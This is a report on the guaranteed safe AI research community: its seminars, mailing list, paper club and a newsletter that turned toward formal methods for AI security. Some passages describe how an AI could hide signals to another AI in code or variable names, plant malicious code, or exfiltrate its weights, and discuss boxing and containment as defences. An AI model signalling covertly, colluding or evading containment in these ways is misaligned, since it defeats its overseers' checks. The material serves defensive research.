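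Other speakers worked on external checks for AI systems rather than explanations of their internals. On 9 January 2025, Martinez Suñé presented *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents*, which covered work with Tan Zhi Xuan on agents that use a large language model to decide what to do. PDDL is a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The language model translates instructions from ordinary language into PDDL, and a conventional planning program then searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a safety constraint.

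If a household robot has the constraint that the stove must never be on while the kitchen is empty, the planner discards every plan that would violate it. Martinez Suñé reported that the method kept agents safe even under severe changes to the input and deliberate attacks, where planning with a language model alone fell short. The method is close to the three-part design in the position paper, since the list of actions is a small world model and the constraint is a specification. Its weak point is the translation into PDDL. If the language model leaves out the rule about the stove, the planner can produce a plan that is correct according to the PDDL description but leaves the stove on in an empty kitchen.

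Samuel Teuber of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology wanted to extend proofs about a neural network to the physical system it controls. Lummis (2026) described the method in the invitation, *GSAI Seminar April 2026*. The first step is to prove, in a logic for physical systems, that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe. The second is to turn those limits into a specification for the neural network and use existing tools to prove that the network meets it. For the gas tank, the first step would show that shutting the valve above 9.5 bar keeps the pressure under 10, and the second would show that the network always signals the valve to shut above 9.5. Together, the two proofs would show that the pressure stays under 10 bar for an unlimited time. Teuber's team tried the method on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance problem. They proved that the controller was safe in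 some scenarios and mapped out the failures in others.

By May 2026 the series had covered the largest commercial systems. In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign disputed the common view that formal verification is too rigid and too hard to scale for large language models. Singh presented methods for certifying properties such as whether a model writes secure code and how likely it is to give catastrophic answers in a conversation. Unlike red-teaming, a certificate can cover a whole class of prompts, as long as someone can define that class in advance.

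Singh was more optimistic about this than the participants in the NSF workshop had been a year earlier. But his certificates cover less than the position paper requires, because they apply to what the model writes and not to what happens after somebody acts on it.

Several talks were about making proofs easier to produce. In March 2026, Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* presented a collection of about 12,500 tasks in which a language model receives a specification and has to write code and prove it correct. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus and Dafny are built for verifying software. A second benchmark used a real cryptography library, where one function can take a human expert days to verify. In preliminary tests, GPT-5-mini, a small model, completed 17 of 65 Lean proofs. An independent researcher known as GasStationManager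 had argued for such work in September 2025, saying that people should require a machine-checkable proof with any code an AI writes, because malicious code that looks normal would be an easy way for a hostile AI to attack (Lummis 2025, *GSAI Seminar August 2025*).

Benjamin Plaut's talk in December 2025 was about learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees have to try roughly every option, which is dangerous when one of them is fatal, such as driving off a cliff. Lummis (2025) explains in *GSAI Seminar December 2025* that Plaut's algorithm can ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar situations. Plaut proved, under standard assumptions, that its total shortfall in performance and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the time it runs, so it asks for help less and less often.

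The talks have much less in common than the name of the series suggests. Teuber, Martinez Suñé and Bengio each used something like a world model, while Jaburi and Singh mostly did without one. A regular attendee would have got a good overview of methods for giving assurances about AI, but the speakers weren't building one system together.

### How many people watched

In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, Lummis (2024) counted eight talks, about 230 subscribers and about 490 RSVPs. The RSVPs averaged about 61 per talk, or 70 per session, because the first two talks shared a session. The recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time.

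The recordings are of hour-long sessions, but the average watch time is about five minutes per view. The total watch time is equivalent to nine or ten people watching each talk in full. Probably a few people watched most of a recording and many left almost immediately, so the number of views greatly overstates how many people followed the arguments.

The event pages on Luma, the registration site, give figures for individual sessions, including the November 2025 session, where Clark Barrett of Stanford spoke about combining AI with automated reasoning (*When AI met AR*).

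| Session | Speaker | People on the Luma count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Omohundro | 68 |
| June 2024 | Kaufmann | 81 |
| August 2024 | Ségerie and Gédéon | 71 |
| November 2024 | Bengio | 98 |
| December 2024 | Jaburi | 42 |
| January 2025 | Martinez Suñé | 44 |
| November 2025 | Barrett | 58 |
| March 2026 | Ehrenborg | 52 |
| May 2026 | Singh | 54 |

Luma labels most of these people as having attended, but the figures appear to count registrations. The five figures for 2024 add up to 360 of that year's 490 RSVPs, which leaves 130 for the other two sessions, in line with the rest. The live audience was much smaller. In "Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars", a proposal for 2026 on the funding site Manifund, Lummis put it at 15 to 25 people, with 80 to 200 replays in the first 90 days.

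The same proposal reports about 260 subscribers, 13% more than at the end of 2024, and about 600 RSVPs "over the past year". The RSVP figure is hard to believe, because Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review* reports only 249 for all of 2025, and adding the sessions with Bengio and Jaburi from late 2024 would still give fewer than 400. The proposal was online by about October 2025, and by then the total since April 2024 would have been around 600, so Lummis may have described a running total as a yearly one.

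Horizon Omega counted 249 RSVPs over six sessions, an average of about 42 per session. A live audience of 15 to 25 would be between a third and three-fifths of that average. If there had been 600 RSVPs over a year of monthly sessions, the average would have been 50, and the same audience would have been at most half of the RSVPs.

The proposal also credits the series with "steady growth". This is true of subscribers, who reached 289 by the end of 2025. But average registrations fell from 70 a session in 2024 to 42 in 2025, and the two known figures for 2026 are a little above 50. Bengio's fame probably explains part of the peak. His session had 98 registrations, while Jaburi's, four weeks later, had 42.

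All the totals come from the organiser, some of them from a fundraising page. They don't separate regulars from people who came once, so the 490 RSVPs in 2024 could represent from about a hundred people to several hundred. They also don't show how many were researchers, or whether a talk changed anyone's work. Lummis proposed a yearly survey of subscribers for 2026, which could help answer these questions.

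Ronak Mehta, who helped create the FVAPPS benchmark, commented on the 2026 funding proposal that Lummis's choice of speakers and topics was a large part of why he got more from these talks than from others. Another commenter, who had come to AI safety from a different field, considered the seminars a crucial chance to meet people and present research. These comments suggest that the series mattered a good deal to a few people, but they are weak evidence about the average attendee, since people who comment on a funding proposal usually want it to succeed.

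### The debate, the mixers and the missing months

Lummis wanted the series to include more than talks. In July 2024 Horizon Events announced sessions on debate and criticism for the second half of the year, along with trial "mixers", online social sessions with breakout rooms for different themes. In December Lummis said he was planning a moderated debate between critics and proponents, followed by a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. The proposal for 2026 again listed a debate with a write-up, as well as four mixers.

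Neither the debate nor the mixers seem to have happened. The eight sessions in Lummis's list for 2024, the six in Horizon Omega's review of 2025 and the known sessions of 2026 are all talks. Money may have been part of the reason, since the 2026 proposal included the debate and mixers only in the larger of its two budgets. There were plenty of critics to invite. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, for example, had recorded his talk against over-claiming in formal verification in autumn 2024.

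The lack of mixers probably mattered more for building a community. Lummis proposed the mixers to turn talks into collaborations, and so evidently didn't expect the talks alone to do this well enough. In half an hour of group discussion on Zoom, people can question a speaker, but two audience members have little chance to discover that they are working on the same problem.

The talks were not always monthly. There were none between the session on 8 August 2024 and Bengio's in November. Lummis said the two-month hiatus was due to the main organiser having an accident. In its funding proposal for 2025, *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events*, Horizon Events listed accidents and burnout among the risks for such a small team and promised 12 seminars for the year.

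The series held six seminars in 2025. None took place between 9 January and 10 July, a much longer gap than the one after the accident. In its review, Horizon Omega doesn't explain the gap, but says that volunteers ran the organisation that year. The session planned for August was postponed to 11 September. Seminars then ran monthly through December, and Horizon Omega secured funding to continue them in 2026.

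The first known session of 2026 was Ehrenborg's on 12 March. Lummis (2026) sent the invitation, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, to the supporters' mailing list only two days beforehand. Teuber and Singh followed on the second Thursdays of April and May. Older recordings, including Omohundro's, appeared on LessWrong in February, where people outside the series might find them.

The latest known talk is by Royce Moon of Enclave Intelligence. Moon's *Containment Verification* proposes verifying the software through which an AI agent acts, while assuming that the model inside might request any action. As with the tank's checker, the proof then holds however the model behaves, but it covers only the actions that the designers have included in their description.

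Registration for Moon's talk was still open on 13 June 2026, two days after that month's second Thursday, so he probably spoke in late June or July. No later session seems to be on public record, so it is unclear whether the series continued into the autumn. A summer without sessions would not mean that the series had ended, since it had resumed after a six-month gap in 2025.

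## The mailing list, reading groups and shared resource lists

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could keep in touch between seminars through *guaranteed-safe-ai*, a Google Group whose messages anyone can read on the web. Around the end of September 2025, its front page listed the 30 most recently active of its 219 conversations. The latest messages in those 30 date from 25 October 2024 to 17 September 2025.

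### Thirty threads

The 30 threads contain 50 messages. Orpheus Lummis, who organises the seminars, started nine of the threads, and Quinn Dougherty started eight. Evan Miyazono started three, as did Marta Bieńkiewicz, who was advertising the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars. Andy Williams started two, and five other people started one each. The table sorts the threads by their subject lines and opening words.

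| Subject | Threads | Messages | Threads with more than one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly seminars | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Papers, projects, funding and news | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Other events | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| The paper club | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Requests for ideas | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Only six threads had a message from anyone other than the person who started them. Nobody replied publicly to any of the nine seminar threads. Lummis wrote all the follow-up messages in those himself, adding details such as a new date or a link to the recording. Most replies in other threads were short and practical. When Agustín Martinez Suñé posted about SafePlanBench, a benchmark he was working on, Miyazono answered that he had just contributed the first $500. Someone else asked who was going to a conference, and Syed Jafri pointed out that applications seemed to have closed.

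Replies also became rarer. Of the 16 threads that ended by mid-February 2025, five had more than one participant, compared with one of the 14 later threads. Nobody seems to have posted between 14 March and 26 May, when the seminars had also stopped. From June, five of the 12 threads were notices from Bieńkiewicz and Williams about events on other topics, such as whether AI agents cooperate.

The list was probably much busier before this. The front page sorts threads by latest message, so the other 189 must have ended before 25 October 2024. At the later rate of just under three threads a month, 189 threads would have taken more than five years, and the list would have started long before the position paper. Unless many of the older threads were spam, members must have started them at a faster rate. One thread from September 2024, about what the paper club should read, drew seven messages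 from five people in under 18 hours. None of the 30 recent threads is as long.

A thread without public replies may still have drawn private responses. Dougherty asked for opinions on zero-knowledge machine learning and gave a link for booking a call with him, so any answers would have been private. In *paper + opportunity for current grad students* (2025), Miyazono offered to nominate students to write a paper with an established figure in the field, and asked members to send him candidates. He also sent the message to a second Google Group whose name begins with "gsai". Supporters therefore had at least one other channel, and the public list doesn't show how much they discussed there.

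Google's view counts don't help much in measuring readership either. The invitation to Yoshua Bengio's seminar had 28 views, and Dougherty's post sharing an article about AI tools, *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)* (2025), had 27. The busy thread from September 2024 had only eight, although five people wrote in it. Members evidently read most messages by email, which the counter presumably misses.

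By 2025, the public list was mainly used for announcements. This was still true that autumn, when Lummis (2025) posted an invitation and later the recording in *GSAI Seminar November 2025*, and no one else replied.

### The paper club

Dougherty also ran a monthly paper club. He proposed meeting on the third Thursday of each month at 10 a.m. Pacific time, with 20 minutes of summary slides followed by group discussion. The paper for 19 September 2024 was about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It used "assume-guarantee" reasoning, in which one proves that each part of a system works correctly if the other parts do, and then combines the proofs.

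The busy thread, *mild democracy for October's paperclub* (2024), was about what to read in October. Dougherty offered a choice between a recent machine-learning paper and a joint study of aviation software, for which he wanted four volunteers to each summarise one source. He was open to other ideas, but anyone who suggested a paper would have to present it. Yudhister Joel Kumar asked why he had picked aviation over a well-known verified program such as seL4 or CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates C programs correctly. Dougherty answered that aviation software has to deal with physics. He also expected people working on guaranteed safe AI to need many ways of checking quality, including some that give very high assurance but don't look like proofs.

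Jason Gross then pointed out that aviation is one of CompCert's main customers. Kris Carlson also supported the aviation topic, and shared a rule from a seminar he had co-chaired that only people who had read a paper could recommend it. Jafri preferred the machine-learning paper and offered to make the slides. The people at the September meeting also liked that paper, so it won.

A model that is right 99% of the time on average gives its user no guarantee that a particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore train a model to give an answer and then prove to a separate checking program that the answer is correct. The proof is interactive, meaning that the program can send queries that the model has to answer.

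Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the numbers are 30 and 42, and the model answers 6. It could prove this by also supplying the numbers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have worked, because every such combination is a multiple of 6. The checker needs only a little arithmetic and no information about how the model works.

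Lecture slides from MIT give two general conditions. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a correct answer, and no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above some small limit δ. The second condition, called soundness, holds for every input. The model itself produces convincing proofs only with high probability, so it will sometimes fail to prove an answer, and the user then knows not to rely on it. The slides describe training such a model either on transcripts of conversations with the checker or by reinforcement learning from the checker's verdicts.

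Dougherty explained the paper's appeal in his newsletter, Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI (2024). Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI only want assurance about the code that AI systems write, while others want it about the neural networks themselves. He thought the paper looked promising for the second group, but that much work remained before the approach could handle anything larger than toy problems. One obstacle is that somebody has to define a correct answer and build a checker for it, which is easy for common divisors but very hard for judging whether a plan is safe.

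*October Paper Club* (2024) records that Lewis Hammond knew Orr Paradise, one of the paper's authors, and offered to invite him to the October meeting. Paradise joined on 17 October, and Jafri reported a lively discussion. The following February, Ronak Mehta told members that Paradise and Shafi Goldwasser would present the work in person at FAR.Labs in Berkeley. FAR.AI may have planned that event independently of the club, but Mehta's message shows that at least one member was still following the paper.

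On 28 October, Dougherty announced on *guaranteed-safe-ai* that the next paper would be about a relational Hoare logic for probabilistic programs. Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving statements of the form "if this is true before the program runs, that will be true afterwards". For the gas tank, one such statement is "if the pressure is at most 10 bar before the checker handles a command, it will be at most 10 bar a minute later". A relational version compares two programs, or two runs of the same program. A probabilistic version allows for programs that make random choices, and a quantitative version works with expected values as well as true-or-false statements.

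Suppose one copy of the tank's software reads a perfect gauge and another reads a gauge with small random errors. One could use a logic of this kind to prove a limit on how far apart the two pressures will be on average. The choice probably appealed to Dougherty because guaranteed safe AI often needs bounds on probabilities, which ordinary Hoare logic doesn't provide. The position paper's example of translating C into Rust also requires comparing two programs.

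It is unclear whether that meeting took place. On Dougherty's schedule it would have been on 21 November, when he was also inviting people to the Proof Scaling Meeting. His next newsletter, *November December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, doesn't mention the club, and none of the later threads on the front page announces another paper. The public record shows two meetings, in September and October 2024, and a plan for a third. There could have been more, because Dougherty had considered adding the whole mailing list to the calendar event, and later invitations might have gone out that way. But if the club had met regularly for a year, there would probably be some trace of it on the list.

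In early 2026, Dougherty announced that he had moved to Washington, DC, and started an in-person AI security reading group, and he invited anyone interested to contact him. The subject matched his newsletter's new focus on formal methods for AI security (*Can we secure AI with formal methods*, 2025). A Washington group may more easily attract people who work in government, but it can't replace the online club for members elsewhere. There is little information on how many people attend or what they read.

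### A bibliography and a list of open problems

A newcomer to guaranteed safe AI has to find papers in several fields that use different terms. In December 2024, Lummis told the mailing list that he aimed to launch a "living" bibliography at guaranteedsafe.ai. His proposal for the 2026 Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, posted about ten months later, still presented it as future work. By then he wanted several people to maintain the site as a community hub for papers, code and talks on world models, specifications and verifiers. He included the hub and the bibliography only in the $30,000 version of his budget. The $10,000 version covered the seminars alone, so he evidently gave the bibliography lower priority than the seminars.

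Members could have used the mailing list to build a simple resource list. In June 2025 Miyazono recommended two benchmarks for verified code and asked which other papers people should be tracking, but nobody answered in the public thread.

A request for open problems a month later went somewhat better. Kumar (2025) was collecting AI safety research questions to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory, and asked for contributions in *contributing to an open problems list*. He already had material from several other research agendas and wanted to add formal verification. Dougherty replied that he often struggled to list open problems for guaranteed safe AI, because much of what he thought about was basic engineering to get better performance out of existing models. He still offered several ideas.

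One idea was to build small prototypes of the gatekeeper from ARIA's programme. Researchers could use a toy problem to study how people write specifications and read proofs, and others could try to break the safeguards. Dougherty had once asked a funder to support a Minecraft version, apparently without success. He also thought there were many open problems in modelling the world with probabilities, but he didn't know which of them ARIA's researchers were already working on.

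Dougherty's most developed suggestion was about hidden messages in code. Two programs can give the same result although they are written differently, and an AI could use the difference as a signal. It might write a sum as x + y to mean "yes" and as y + x to mean "no". A second AI reading the code would get the message, while a test of the program's output would find nothing wrong. Dougherty sketched a certificate that two programs give the same results, have the same number of symbols, take the same number of steps and match on whether they contain an unused argument. He was not satisfied with the sketch because he had no example of a real message that could pass through the kind of channel he had defined. The certificate also wouldn't catch an AI that wrote an offer of a bribe into the name of a variable.

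Kumar was particularly interested in the world-modelling problems and said he would follow up privately. It is unclear whether any of Dougherty's ideas reached the conference. Dougherty's difficulty is revealing because he ran the paper club and wrote the newsletter, and would have been among those best placed to know the field's open problems. New researchers often need a list of open problems to choose a first project. ARIA's programme thesis partly filled this role, but only for one agenda.

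Supporters eventually got a shared reading list, under a different name. In May 2026 Apart Research directed applicants for a fellowship to "awesome-secure-program-synthesis", a curated list of work on secure program synthesis. That field covers only part of what Lummis had planned to include, so someone looking for work on modelling a power grid or a household would probably need to search elsewhere.

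The *guaranteed-safe-ai* tag on the forum LessWrong collects posts by supporters and critics, including Nora Ammann's reply to critiques of the approach. LessWrong also has *Secure Program Synthesis*, a series of posts by Dougherty, Miyazono and others. By spring 2026, six of these posts had 42 comments in total, almost as many as the messages in the mailing list's 30 threads. But more than half of the comments were on a single post about AI finding security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

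## The newsletter and its change of name

Quinn Dougherty started his newsletter, Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI, in July 2024, two months before the first known meeting of his paper club. The newsletter lasted much longer than the club. He was still publishing it in the summer of 2026, under its third title, and by then he wrote mainly about AI security.

### A newsletter by a former sceptic

In the welcome issue, Dougherty promised a monthly roundup of news with his "biased and wrong takes", and perhaps a remark on an older paper he had happened to read. Steve Omohundro suggested the title, and Ben Goldhaber reviewed the draft and came up with a baseball metaphor. Both had co-written the position paper. The newsletter was free, and readers could pay to signal support but got nothing extra for it.

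Dougherty was an unusual champion of guaranteed safe AI, because he had spent several years telling people that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. He explained that he had mostly been arguing against a very strong version of the idea, in which someone defines an aligned AI and then proves that a system fits the definition. Guaranteed safe AI appealed to him because its supporters treated safety as a matter of degree. They had what he called a "swiss cheese" mindset, in which every safety measure has holes, so engineers stack several and hope that the holes don't line up. The gas tank would have an alarm and a relief valve as well as its checker. He added that proof assistants had played a big role in his career, which biased him towards plans that would use his experience.

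He wrote that the position papers were fine but needed a roadmap, ideally one detailed enough to estimate how many people each part would take. He invited readers to the August seminar but called the post behind it "pretty pie-in-the-sky". He put "jk" (just kidding) in the title of his section on funding opportunities because most of them had already closed.

Dougherty also warned readers not to assume that an AI that is good at proofs will become good at software. Google DeepMind had just announced AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean and reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result seemed relevant because proofs are, in a precise mathematical sense, programs. But Lean's main library suits classical mathematics, in which one can prove that something exists without showing how to find it. For example, a classical proof might establish that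 one of two locked boxes contains a key, but nobody could turn that proof into a program that fetches the key.

He was unsure whether to include the paper by Gross and colleagues on proofs about small neural networks. He thought guaranteed safe AI was more about verifying what models produce than about verifying the models. But he liked how the paper handled ablation, a way to study part of a network by replacing its output and seeing what changes. Researchers usually substitute an average or random value. A proof has to cover the worst case, so Gross's team had to substitute the most damaging value.

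### Thirteen issues in two years

Dougherty kept to his monthly schedule for four issues. Four of the issues have exact dates on LessWrong, where he posts as Quinn. The other dates in the table are estimates based on events he mentions. Dougherty told the mailing list on 18 September that the September 2024 issue would come out the following week.

| Issue | Published | Time since the previous issue |
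|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Late July 2024 | |
| August 2024 | August 2024 | About a month |
| September 2024 | About 25 September 2024 | About a month |
| October 2024 | 28 October 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| November–December 2024 | 22 January 2025 | 86 days |
| January–February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | 37 days |
| March–April 2025 | 20 April 2025 | 51 days |
| May–June 2025 | June 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks |
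| Autumn 2025 | About October 2025 | About 4 months |
| First issue under the new name | About late November 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Early 2026 | After late January 2026 | 2 months or more |
| April–May 2026 | May 2026 | Probably 2 to 3 months |
| June–July 2026 | Summer 2026 | 1 to 3 months |

The nine issues after October 2024 came out about ten weeks apart on average. Dougherty often apologised for the delays, including for "radio silence last month" when he sent the November–December issue to the *guaranteed-safe-ai* mailing list. The longest gap, in the summer of 2025, happened mostly because he had broken an ankle in three places. The seminars had stopped in 2024 for a similar reason. Each activity depended on one person, and nobody else was ready to take over when that person was unwell. In autumn 2025, Dougherty wrote that he probably couldn't get back to a monthly schedule without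 some friends to help.

### What he covered

In the September 2024 issue of Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI, Dougherty discussed four pieces of research or commentary and two sets of job openings. He began with the mathematician Terence Tao, who had tried OpenAI's latest model and judged that it had improved from an incompetent graduate student to a mediocre one. Dougherty, who was interested in what this meant for software, thought that models struggled with Lean for "embarrassingly non-profound" reasons, such as parts of its library being in different places in different versions. He expected that obstacle to disappear eventually (a year later, he noted that it had become much smaller). He wrote that he had thought for five minutes about whether it was harder for an AI to reason well or to turn good reasoning into Lean code, and still wasn't ready to bet on either.

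The next item was a post by David Manheim that used self-driving cars as a worked example of provable safety. Most objections in the comments were about assumptions that Manheim had not stated, and he responded by stating more of them, even in the title. One commenter suggested renaming the area "provable safety modulo assumptions", so that researchers could measure progress by how far they reduced the assumptions. Another agreed but thought the phrase was too long to catch on, and preferred "guarantee", because a shop can guarantee that a product meets a certain standard and nobody takes that for a mathematical proof. Dougherty agreed that people should be clearer about their assumptions.

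He then recommended the paper on self-proving models that the club was about to read, and a conference talk called "Types Are Not Safe". A type system is a set of rules that a computer uses to check a program before running it. The simplest rules catch mistakes such as adding a number to a name. Lean uses a far more expressive type system to check proofs. Dougherty argued that even this covers a narrow kind of correctness. A type checker doesn't detect, for instance, whether the starting values entered into a flight simulation will send the plane into a hillside.

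AI could make it much easier to express more properties as types. Dougherty argued that this would only move the problem, because people would then have to ask where the specification came from. They would also face what he calls the world-spec gap, the difference between the specification and the world it is meant to describe. The sun heating the gas tank is an example of this gap.

Topos was hiring researchers in Oxford to work on world models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute was hiring people to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that deploying a particular model would be acceptable. Including the job openings, four of the six items in the issue concerned assurance about AI systems. One of the other two was about AI-written proofs, and the last was about the limits of verified code.

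By mid-2025 his selection had changed, and all four of his technical items for May and June were about AI-written proofs and verified code. One was a mathematical result that the company Morph had translated into 3,599 lines of Lean, after people had divided the proof into 67 steps. Another was a method for making a language model's provider deliver its code with a proof that the code is safe in a chosen respect. The other two were the benchmarks Verina and CLEVER. On Verina's 189 programming tasks, the best model wrote correct code 61% of the time but a successful proof only 3.6% of the time. The main news about assurance for AI systems themselves was the launch of Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

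Part of the reason was probably that Dougherty had more work on verified code to report. Researchers were publishing one benchmark for it after another, while hardly anyone had a new world model or gatekeeper to show.

The same issue contained an argument that foreshadowed the newsletter's later direction. Morph had claimed that nobody needs to trust an AI system if anyone can independently check its outputs, which it called "trustless alignment". Dougherty replied that Morph was describing boxing, which means policing the boundary between an AI and the world. An aligned AI wouldn't need that policing. He wasn't sure whether the distinction was important or too small for anyone but a regular LessWrong reader to notice.

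### Why he dropped "guaranteed"

In autumn 2025 Dougherty asked his readers what they thought of a new name for the newsletter. In the next issue, around Thanksgiving, he renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* He still liked the position paper behind the old title, but he gave three reasons for the change.

He found the old framing "very scifi". He expected to achieve more through work that was obvious, fairly easy and uncontroversial, but nobody would do by default. The issue also reported a result of the kind he had in mind. The company BlueRock had published the specifications and proofs for NOVA, a hypervisor, which is software that lets several virtual computers share one physical machine while keeping them apart. Engineers can prove things about a hypervisor today because it is a program with a limited job. Proving that a household robot will do no harm would require a world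 model of the household, which nobody has.

But the more modest goal also leaves out much of the position paper's purpose. A secure computer can stop an AI system from escaping or a thief from copying it, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that the operators allow. Dougherty's argument is strongest if the ambitious version won't be ready in time, which he didn't try to show in the issue.

Dougherty also worried that "guarantee" suggests a single layer of defence with no holes. He wants people to see formal verification as one layer among several, as in the Swiss cheese model, where every layer has holes. For example, someone can correctly prove that an encryption program always gives the right output, but if the specification doesn't cover timing, an attacker may still work out the secret key from how long the program takes to run. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel.

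Dougherty's complaint was about the word more than the research. The layered mindset had drawn him to guaranteed safe AI, and the position paper recommends backups. A year earlier, a commenter on Manheim's post had liked "guarantee" because it sounded weaker than "proof", but Dougherty had come to think it sounded too strong. People evidently hear the word differently, which is a good reason to avoid it in a title.

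Finally, he wanted to connect AI security and formal methods more directly than the old framing allowed. When he consulted his readers, he said he wanted people in AI security to know what to ask of formal methods researchers when a crisis comes, and he wanted those researchers to see AI security as their most important customer. He explained that he was using "AI security" to mean boxing, because some people use the term for an AI system's ability to hack. His prompt to an image generator for the new cover picture began with "i'm keeping AI in a box".

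The picture replaced the baseball one, which was supposed to show a player who was safe. Dougherty now pointed out that the player was clearly out, and joked that he had been testing his readers and they had all failed.

The newsletter's old web address now led to an address at for-all.dev, where Dougherty also planned to publish his technical reports. The domain belongs to Forall LLC, which describes itself as a small contractor "bridging the cultures between AI and formal methods". Dougherty told readers that the newsletter's scope would stay largely the same, apart from a more explicit focus on AI security.

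The first issue under the new name supports this. Of the seven papers whose abstracts he included, five were about AI-written proofs or verified code, much as in the spring, and four of those were benchmarks. The sixth described a way to check a language model's reasoning step by step in Lean. The seventh was a proposed treaty to stop the premature development of superintelligence, in which "verification" means checking that countries comply.

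Although the newsletter was about not trusting AI output without a check, he had also asked Google's Gemini to rewrite most of the abstracts in the style of a tale of chivalry. He clearly warned readers that he had not checked the results for mistakes, and they could follow links to the originals.

Two of the benchmarks illustrate why Dougherty kept returning to specifications. The 82% success rate in Dafny that Ehrenborg later reported at the seminars came from the vericoding benchmark, which gives the model a finished specification. VerifyThisBench gives the model only a description in ordinary language, so it has to write the specification, the code and the proof. Even the best models tested, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, passed less than 4% of the time. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the missing specification doesn't explain the whole gap. Dougherty also recommended a Galois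 blog post titled "Specifications don't exist" and called for someone to fund an organisation that would work on finding out what people want from a program and on checking that the specification matches it.

He saw a practical use for ordinary security audits too. Nobody has the resources to prove everything, so an AI tool that searches code for likely weaknesses could show which parts most need a proof. He was interested in one such tool, Noa from the company Logical Intelligence, although he hadn't used it and disliked its focus on cryptocurrency.

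### Too much to cover

The contents changed more clearly in early 2026. Dougherty again covered a benchmark for proofs about code, with 500 tasks from 23 real software projects, but his other technical items were about protecting AI models and the machines they run on. One team had built a minimal system for running a language model on top of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Two papers dealt with checking that a model's output comes from the computation it is supposed to come from. Such a check would make it harder for an attacker inside a data centre to smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Dougherty also passed on a British government request for advice on securing the computers used for advanced AI. The September 2024 issue had nothing comparable to these security items.

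The tone also became more urgent. Nicholas Carlini, who had spoken at the Vienna workshop, had said that Anthropic's Opus was better than he was at finding previously unknown security flaws. Dougherty told his readers to consider themselves conscripted. He printed a few lines of code that would repeatedly set one AI agent to look for flaws in a piece of software and another to fix them, and asked readers to adapt it to software they knew well. He warned them not to overwhelm the volunteers who maintain such software with poor AI-written fixes.

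By then so many people were writing about secure program synthesis that he called the subject too big and overwhelming. He stopped promising to cover it, or the whole area where AI meets formal methods, and said he would concentrate on uses in AI security. He assumed that progress in secure program synthesis would not reach AI security unless somebody worked to apply it. In autumn 2025 he had already warned that venture capital going into formal methods would not improve AI security by default, and had predicted that most new companies working on AI for mathematics would move into software.

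By the April–May issue the title had changed again, to "AI Security via Formal Methods", dropping the question in the previous title. Dougherty wrote this issue in a hurry so that readers would see it in time for a hackathon, and he covered events, new companies and funding but no research. He also mentioned talk that he was not doing the best possible job. He wrote that there was room for competition, or even for a coup, and offered to help anyone who volunteered. He particularly hoped someone would start a parallel newsletter on secure program synthesis. It is unclear whether anybody accepted.

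Quinn also lists a June–July 2026 issue on his LessWrong page, and by September he had added no later one. The newsletter had gaps in the previous two years, so a quiet August and September would not be strong evidence that it had stopped.

### Who read it

Dougherty doesn't seem to have published a subscriber count. The best public figures are the points and comments on LessWrong, where members vote on posts and the votes of established members count for more. In May 2025 the four issues with exact dates had these totals:

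| Issue | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| November–December 2024 | 17 | 0 |
| January–February 2025 | 15 | 1 |
| March–April 2025 | 6 | 0 |

Together they had 45 points and one comment. Dougherty's February 2023 post on the mistakes people make when they rely on formal proof for alignment had 63 points and 18 comments. Under LessWrong's *guaranteed-safe-ai* tag, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", by Andrew Dickson, had 135 points and 60 comments, and Nora Ammann's reply to critics had 44 points and 14 comments. People on LessWrong were therefore willing to argue about the subject, but they didn't do it under the newsletter. The newsletter lists recent papers and job openings, which give readers less to disagree with than an essay does.

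These figures are a poor guide to the number of subscribers. Someone who gets the newsletter by email can read every issue without opening LessWrong, and the posts there mainly link to the newsletter's own site. Even a newsletter with a large audience can get few reactions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* has over 23,000 subscribers, according to its sign-up page, but three of its issues have 16, 26 and 32 of what appear to be likes, or roughly one for every 900 subscribers. This ratio can't be used to estimate Dougherty's subscribers, because LessWrong points and likes are different things. Applied to the 17 points for his November–December issue, it would give about 16,000 subscribers, which is hard to believe when the seminars had fewer than 300.

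In early 2026 Dougherty thanked aisafety.com, a site that maps the AI safety field, for sending him many new readers. He believed that many of his other readers came from formal methods and might be wondering who the people worried about AI were. If so, he was reaching both of the groups he wanted to bring together, although he gave no numbers for either. Readers also told him why they liked the newsletter. He felt that about half of their reasons were that he writes the way he talks, which assured them that a person had written it.

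## The 2026 hackathon and fellowship, and earlier ways in

Before 2026, nobody seems to have run a training programme specifically for guaranteed safe AI. Newcomers could watch the seminars, join the paper club while it lasted or answer a job advert in Quinn Dougherty's newsletter. Those who wanted a supervised first research project would usually apply to a general AI safety programme.
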